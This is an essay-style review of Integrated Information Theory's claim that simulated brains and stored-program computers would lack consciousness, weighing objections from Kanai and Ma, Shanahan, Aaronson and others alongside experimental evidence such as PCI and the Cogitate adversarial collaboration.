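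According to IIT, consciousness depends on physical connections. In the original system, P acts on other units through its own connections, whereas in the computer, the stored value of P can affect the others only through the multiplexer and the program, which also carry every other influence. But high-level organisation can't be irrelevant under IIT, since the theory treats neurons, rather than the molecules inside them, as the likely elements of human consciousness. The rule about units is therefore needed to explain why neurons may count and simulated neurons may not.

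Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, challenge IIT on this point. They agree with Tononi and Koch that consciousness must depend on what a system is in itself, and that it isn't enough for an observer to describe it as computing something. They propose that a machine shares a brain's conscious properties if it has the same internal organisation, meaning that its own physical states respond to every relevant intervention as the brain's states would. They don't say that any existing computer meets this condition, only that a stored-program computer "may or may not" do so.

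Their example has two on–off variables, x and y, and an outside input u. At each step, x takes the previous value of y, and y comes on if exactly one of x and u was on. A computer can store x and y in two registers. If someone holds the y register at 1, that single change affects every later step, as it would in the original. An unfolded feedforward copy represents y separately in each layer, so someone would have to fix y in every layer to get the same effect. By Kanai and Ma's standard, only the computer with two registers has the right organisation. A functionalist can therefore agree with IIT that internal feedback matters, and so that an unfolded brain might be unconscious, but still think a simulated brain might be conscious.

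Kanai and Ma trace their disagreement with IIT to two assumptions. The first is that a computer's basic units are its hardware elements. They regard this choice as imposed from outside and suggest that the system's own units might be combinations of hardware variables. The second assumption is exclusion, without which a computer could have many faint experiences at the level of its transistors and a rich one at the level of the simulated brain. Kanai and Ma claim only that the question of simulated consciousness depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false.

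IIT's supporters can answer that they do consider coarser units, so the hardware is only a starting point, and that the rule about units determines which ones are acceptable. This fairly answers the charge that they chose the units arbitrarily, but Kanai and Ma can still reject the rule. They would need to reject it even if they gave up exclusion, because without acceptable units IIT has no coarse-grained system to assess. Kanai and Ma's own account is also incomplete. They acknowledge that their main theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they haven't settled which of a system's many levels of organisation matter for consciousness. Neither side has a way of finding the right grain that the other would accept.

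### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, attacks the claim about simulated brains more directly. He adapts a thought experiment of Chalmers's in which electronic devices gradually replace a person's neurons while her behaviour stays the same. If each device were a physical neuron with the same connections as the old one, the result would be consistent with IIT. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Shanahan's devices instead only pass signals between the remaining neurons and an external computer that simulates the missing ones. As the computer replaces more neurons, the physical connections between them disappear too.

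Shanahan thinks Tononi and Koch must say that consciousness gradually fades during this procedure. But exclusion means the change need not be gradual, because the remaining neurons could abruptly split into separate complexes, as the two halves of the brain can. Either way, the person ends up with almost no experience but keeps saying that nothing has changed.

Shanahan imagines that the patient is Tononi, who doesn't know about the operation, and calls the result Twin Tononi. Twin Tononi still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then a scan shows him that his biological neurons are idle. He could refuse to believe the scan, deny his own consciousness or give up his objection to functionalism, and Shanahan expects him to do the last. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin was wrong about being conscious. Yet matching chains of cause and effect lead both men to make the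 same claims, and neither measured his own Φ to reach them.

The problem resembles the one about the unfolded copy of Tononi, and IIT's supporters can give the same answer, that only the original has an experience to know about. Shanahan adds a description of the self-knowledge he thinks IIT would require. A system might calculate its own Φ, find a high value and correctly report that it was conscious, while a digital copy would find a low value and correctly report that it was not. Human brains don't calculate their own Φ, so according to Shanahan, IIT can't explain why Tononi's claim to know that he is conscious is any better than his twin's.

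Shanahan also describes a version with torture. Someone turns Tononi into his digital twin, tortures the twin, and then switches the biological neurons back on, updated with everything that happened in the meantime. Tononi would remember agony and complain about it, although according to IIT there was hardly any experience during the torture. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before he is switched back. Someone who sincerely believes IIT should readily accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

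He is probably right, but someone could believe IIT and still refuse the offer. A person who thought the theory 90% likely would still face a one-in-ten chance of being tortured, and $10,000 is poor compensation for that. The offer tests how confident a person is in the theory, and their answer should depend on the evidence for it.

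## How well supported is the theory that the conclusion depends on?

Tononi and Koch propose testing IIT first where conditions are close to ideal, and extrapolating only if it does well there. They don't ask anyone to accept their view of computers based on the theory's axioms alone. The ideal subject is oneself, or another healthy adult who can describe her experiences, followed by monkeys trained to give similar reports. Machines and computer simulations come last, along with other hard cases such as newborn babies.

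Tononi and Koch would also like to see tests of whether Φ collapses under anaesthesia and rises again in dreams, and whether experience changes when someone inactivates a region inside the brain's main complex but not when the region lies outside it. Nobody has answered the first question as they pose it, because nobody has measured the Φ of a whole brain, though researchers have measured something simpler.

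### The brain's response to a magnetic pulse

A magnetic pulse from a coil held near the scalp stimulates a patch of cortex, and electrodes record how the rest of the cortex responds. In a conscious person, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it either stays close to the coil or spreads uniformly. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how well the recording compresses and expresses this as a single number. A repetitive response compresses easily and scores low, while a widespread and varied one scores high.

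By 2015, researchers had found that PCI fell in every kind of unconsciousness they tested and was high in every conscious person they tested, including neurological patients. Measuring it doesn't require the patient's cooperation, so it is valuable for people who can't respond. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, reports that it is moving toward clinical use.

Tononi and Koch count this as a confirmed prediction. IIT did inspire PCI, since a widespread response suggests integration and a varied one suggests information. But PCI doesn't measure Φ, and Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that it doesn't approximate Φ either. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in the sense that physicists can calculate how much their answers will differ. PCI is more like GDP as a guide to a country's standard of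 living, which is informative even though no formula connects the two. PCI also reflects at most two of IIT's axioms. Other stand-ins for Φ often disagree with one another, and when researchers changed the settings of simple simulated systems, some rose while others fell.

The PCI results also fit other theories. Global workspace theory, which emphasizes broadcasting, would predict a richer response in people who are awake. The same prediction would follow from what Barrett and colleagues call "weak" IIT, which concerns measurable brain properties that accompany consciousness in particular settings. "Strong" IIT identifies consciousness with the theory's own quantities in every physical system. Only strong IIT implies anything about computers, and PCI gives no reason to prefer it to the weak version.

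### Does a brain have a Φ?

Barrett and colleagues think that even better recordings would not allow a direct test, because Φ is not well defined for brains. Calculating Φ requires the probability of each possible next state given the present state alone. This works for logic gates that update in step. But if a brain's state is described by which neurons are firing now, what happens next also depends on what they were doing a moment ago, so the present state doesn't fix the probabilities. IIT requires a comparison of all grains, and the calculation has no unique answer if even one of them depends on the past in this way. Barrett and colleagues discuss including the system's whole past, but for some systems the result never settles on a value as more of the past is included.

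A 2026 preprint, *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, reports that Φ falls in small groups of neurons during non-REM sleep, and falls most when the neurons go quiet together. Φ is closer to the theory than PCI is. But a value calculated from recorded activity applies to a simplified description of the circuit at one grain, and IIT requires the grain at which Φ is highest. Many other measures would also fall when a whole population of neurons stops firing.

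Extrapolating from people to machines is difficult because what IIT implies for a human brain can't be calculated exactly and compared with the plentiful evidence about human consciousness. It can be calculated exactly for small idealised circuits, such as Findlay and colleagues' 117-unit computer, but nobody has independent evidence about whether those circuits are conscious.

A related objection appeared in the same journal as Tononi and Koch's paper, in *A comment on Tononi & Koch (2015) Consciousness* (2016). The comment came from the University of Sussex and is almost certainly by Adam Barrett, the lead author of the 2026 critique. Barrett and colleagues cite his work of that year for the point that fundamental physics describes continuous fields, whereas IIT needs separate units that change in separate steps. In an earlier paper, *An integration of integrated information theory with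 fundamental physics*, Barrett had suggested applying the theory to fields directly. The brain's electromagnetic field, rather than its neurons, would then be conscious, and neurons would matter because they allow the field to take on complex shapes. Tononi and Koch can reply that they never claimed neurons were fundamental, only that the theory picks out the grain with the highest Φ. If Barrett is right, though, someone would have to redo the analysis of computers for the fields in a chip, and the result might differ.

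### Testing IIT against a rival

The largest direct test so far is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium organised it to test IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, the version of workspace theory that gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. Tononi and Koch took part, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

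The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for occasional targets. The teams scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. IIT's supporters expect the main complex to lie mostly at the back of the cortex, and they made three predictions.

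| IIT's prediction | What the experiment found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The back of the cortex carries the most information about what a person sees, and adding prefrontal signals doesn't help | From the implanted electrodes, a program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% in prefrontal cortex; adding prefrontal signals didn't improve accuracy | Passed, though IIT's supporters had not treated this test as critical |
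| Activity at the back lasts as long as the image does | 25 of 657 electrodes there tracked the image's duration; information about category lasted, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second | Passed by the agreed criteria |
| Early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects stay synchronised at gamma frequencies while the person sees the image | Synchrony was brief, at lower frequencies, and mostly a by-product of the image's appearance | Failed |

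The rival theory did no better. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern at the predicted times.

IIT's supporters blame the failed prediction partly on sparse data, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. This explanation is reasonable, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that sampling was limited. The supporters also suggest that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, but this changes the prediction and needs a new experiment. They also say that the results corroborate their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. This goes too far, because participants saw every image clearly. The experiment therefore shows where information about a conscious sight is, but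 not that activity there would be enough for seeing.

Even if IIT had clearly passed all three tests, we would have learned little about computers. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain because nobody can easily test its mathematical core. A supporter of IIT could place the main complex in a different part of the cortex without changing the definition of Φ. Several other theories also predict that the back of the cortex is important. The prediction that failed, about synchrony, was more distinctive of IIT.

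A prediction closer to IIT's core is that a silent neuron still contributes to experience if it could have fired, because its silence makes some past and future states of the system less likely. Tononi and Koch compare such a neuron to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. The same neuron disabled by a drug would be just as silent but would contribute nothing. Their case against consciousness in simulated brains uses the same idea, that consciousness depends on what physical parts can do to one another as well as on what they are doing.

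UvA's *INTREPID*, a project page at the University of Amsterdam, describes a second adversarial collaboration, which tests IIT against two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs. In February 2025, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) listed the role of inactive neurons among the project's questions and described the experiments as still to be done. INTREPID does not appear to have published results since. A clean test will be difficult because if disabling silent neurons changes nothing else in the brain, the subject's report can't change either. If it does change something else, the rival theories can use that to explain a change in the report. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of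 consciousness*, set out further tests of IIT against workspace theory, this time in monkeys and mice.

### Aaronson's unconscious circuits

The best-known objection to IIT came from Scott Aaronson in May 2014. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he argued that some systems with an enormous Φ do nothing that anyone would call intelligent or conscious.

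His example has *n* variables, each holding a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime. At every step the system treats its *n* numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at *n* different points, keeping only the remainders after division by *p*. Every new value depends on every old one. Now divide the variables into two groups, A and B. Hold B's numbers fixed, choose A's at random, and measure in bits how much B's next values vary. This is the "effective information" from A to B, written EI. The matrix that carries out the step, a Vandermonde matrix, loses as little information as possible between any two groups, so for every division

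$$EI(A\to B)=EI(B\to A)=\min(|A|,|B|)\,\log_2 p$$

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of variables in the groups. The version of Φ that Aaronson used adds the two directions together. To find the weakest division, it first divides each sum by the size of the smaller group, so that lopsided divisions don't win automatically. Here that produces a tie between all divisions, and Φ has no definite value. Aaronson broke the tie by keeping only the first half of the matrix's rows and using each one twice. The weakest division now puts identical rows together in two equal halves. Each half then has only *n*/4 different rows, which gives

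$$\Phi=\tfrac{n}{4}\log_2 p+\tfrac{n}{4}\log_2 p=\tfrac{n}{2}\log_2 p$$

That is half of all the information the system can hold, and Φ grows without limit as *n* does. Aaronson estimates that with about 10<sup>14</sup> variables, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do. He also noticed that he had made the system less integrated to give it a high Φ, which suggests that something was wrong with that version of the definition.

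Aaronson argues that sparse circuits, in which each output depends on only a few inputs, can have nearly the same effect as circuits whose gates connect directly to billions of others. He is responding to the possible objection that no real logic gate has that many connections. Sparse circuits of this kind are the basis of another family of error-correcting codes.

Tononi replied within days in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson published with his own response in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi mentioned that Aaronson hadn't used the latest version of Φ, but he accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. The Φ of a grid with *n* gates would be roughly √*n*, so a grid with a hundred times as many gates would have about ten times the Φ. A single row of gates would have only a tiny Φ, however long it was.

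Tononi defends IIT by arguing that science often overturns common sense, as it did with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson replies that some clear cases fix what we mean by a word. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would conclude that it wasn't measuring temperature. He is as sure that a grid of XOR gates isn't conscious as he is that boiling water is hot. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone can check the temperature of boiling water by other means, and nobody can check whether a grid is conscious that way. But it does give Tononi reason to say what would show that IIT was measuring the wrong thing.

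Tononi replies by appealing to the facts of neuroscience, including the fact that the cerebellum isn't conscious. Aaronson finds this inconsistent, and asks how Tononi can know that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness of its own if intuition can't tell us that a grid is unconscious. Tononi can partly answer this. People who lose their cerebellum report no loss of experience, which is good evidence that it adds nothing to *their* consciousness, and there is no such evidence about the grid. But this evidence supports IIT only as a theory of which parts of a brain contribute to a person's experience. It doesn't show that a system with little integration has no experience of its own, which Tononi and Koch need for their conclusion about computers.

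Tononi also asks Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. The wall is experienced as a whole expanse of places, like the blank screen in Tononi's later work with Albantakis, and Tononi thinks a grid is the kind of mechanism that could produce this experience. Aaronson objects that seeing a wall doesn't make the wall conscious. Haun and Tononi developed the idea about grids in 2019, and Barrett and colleagues consider it one of IIT's real achievements. In a grid of neurons, connected groups overlap in the same pattern as the regions one can pick out in a visual scene. No other major theory explains why space feels extended. This explanation counts in IIT's favour, although matching an already known structure is weaker support than predicting a new one.

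Barrett and colleagues use the same account to soften Aaronson's objection. According to IIT, an inactive grid would experience only empty space, and that experience would never change. They call this a minimal form of consciousness regardless of the grid's Φ, and propose describing consciousness along several dimensions. Their proposal is sensible, but it gives up the claim that Φ alone measures the amount of consciousness.

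Aaronson's objection weakens the argument about machines less than it weakens IIT as a whole. If the grid isn't conscious, as he believes, then a high Φ isn't sufficient for consciousness, but he allows that it might still be necessary. Tononi and Koch need only the claim that it is necessary, since they argue from low Φ to little consciousness. Without the identity between consciousness and integrated information, however, they would need another reason to think a high Φ is necessary.

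### From the axioms to Φ

That reason is supposed to come from the axioms. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of them are not self-evident and that the rest say too little to narrow down a theory. The exclusion axiom is the clearest example of the first problem. Barrett and colleagues defend it as a reasonable assumption but concede that introspection doesn't make it obvious. Yet the conclusion about simulated brains depends on it, as Kanai and Ma point out. On the second problem, Aaronson could find no derivation of Φ in the papers he read, and he asks why the formula keeps changing if the postulates determine it.

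In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) criticises an intuition behind the information axiom. Tononi says that a person looking into a dark room rules out not only light but everything else she might have seen, and that this is why she is more conscious than a light sensor. Cerullo doesn't share the intuition and finds no argument for it. Brains do distinguish a huge number of states, but he thinks this follows from their job of representing the world and shows nothing special about consciousness.

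Cerullo invents a deliberately trivial rival, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, to show how little the neuroscience supports IIT. It equates consciousness with the amount of information circulating in loops, beyond what circulates in the parts. Like IIT, it implies that the cerebellum is unconscious, because its modules have few connections with one another, and that cutting the connection between the brain's hemispheres produces two minds. This agreement is not surprising, since the parody borrows a good deal from IIT, including the comparison of the whole with its parts. Cerullo's other explanation of the cerebellum is a bigger problem for IIT. He suggests that the cerebellum isn't conscious because it coordinates movement, whereas consciousness goes with functions like attention and planning. A functionalist could say the same, and would have no reason to deny consciousness to a computer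 that performed those functions.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The dispute over IIT became public after the Cogitate team announced its first results in June 2023. On 16 September, 124 researchers published an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Down To Earth's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* reports that David Chalmers agreed the theory has many problems but compared the label "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Erik Hoel, who studied under Tononi and has published criticisms of IIT, defended the theory in The Intrinsic Perspective. His article, *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, argues that a panel of experts shouldn't settle such questions by declaration.

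Many of the signatories set out their reasons at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Neuroscience*). They accept that research on measures such as PCI is scientific, but say that it doesn't test IIT's core claims. Calculating a person's Φ would mean considering every component at every scale, from quantum events to brain regions, which they think is impossible in principle. They say that a consciousness with no observable consequences, like that of an inactive grid, is no better than a soul. They also worry that an untested theory could influence decisions about abortion, unresponsive patients and the treatment of AI.

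Their best point is that experiments on IIT haven't tested its claim that consciousness is integrated information. Their inference that IIT is therefore "unscientific" is weaker. Physicists can't calculate the motion of every molecule in a glass of water either, but they test their theories through the consequences they can work out. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the Cogitate study, replied in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*: "Not only did we test it, we managed to falsify one of its predictions." But that prediction came from IIT's account of the human cortex, not from a calculated Φ, so its failure doesn't refute the claim that consciousness is integrated information. IIT's account of the brain can be tested, but what it says about other systems has hardly been tested so far.

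Tononi, Koch and a large group of colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis et al.). They point to decades of conceptual, mathematical and experimental work, and say that IIT explains consciousness in objective, testable terms. They see the attack as a sign of crisis in computational functionalism, which IIT challenges by starting from experience. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) examines the charge and considers what the field could learn from the dispute.

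Calling IIT "pseudoscience" doesn't prove that functionalism is in crisis, since one can reject IIT without being a functionalist. Tononi and colleagues have a stronger case if they ask for IIT to be treated like other theories. Hoel told Scientific American that the complaint about missing tests applies to other theories of consciousness too. Functionalists who say that a simulated brain would be conscious are also extrapolating from human beings, and no experiment has tested that claim about a computer either.
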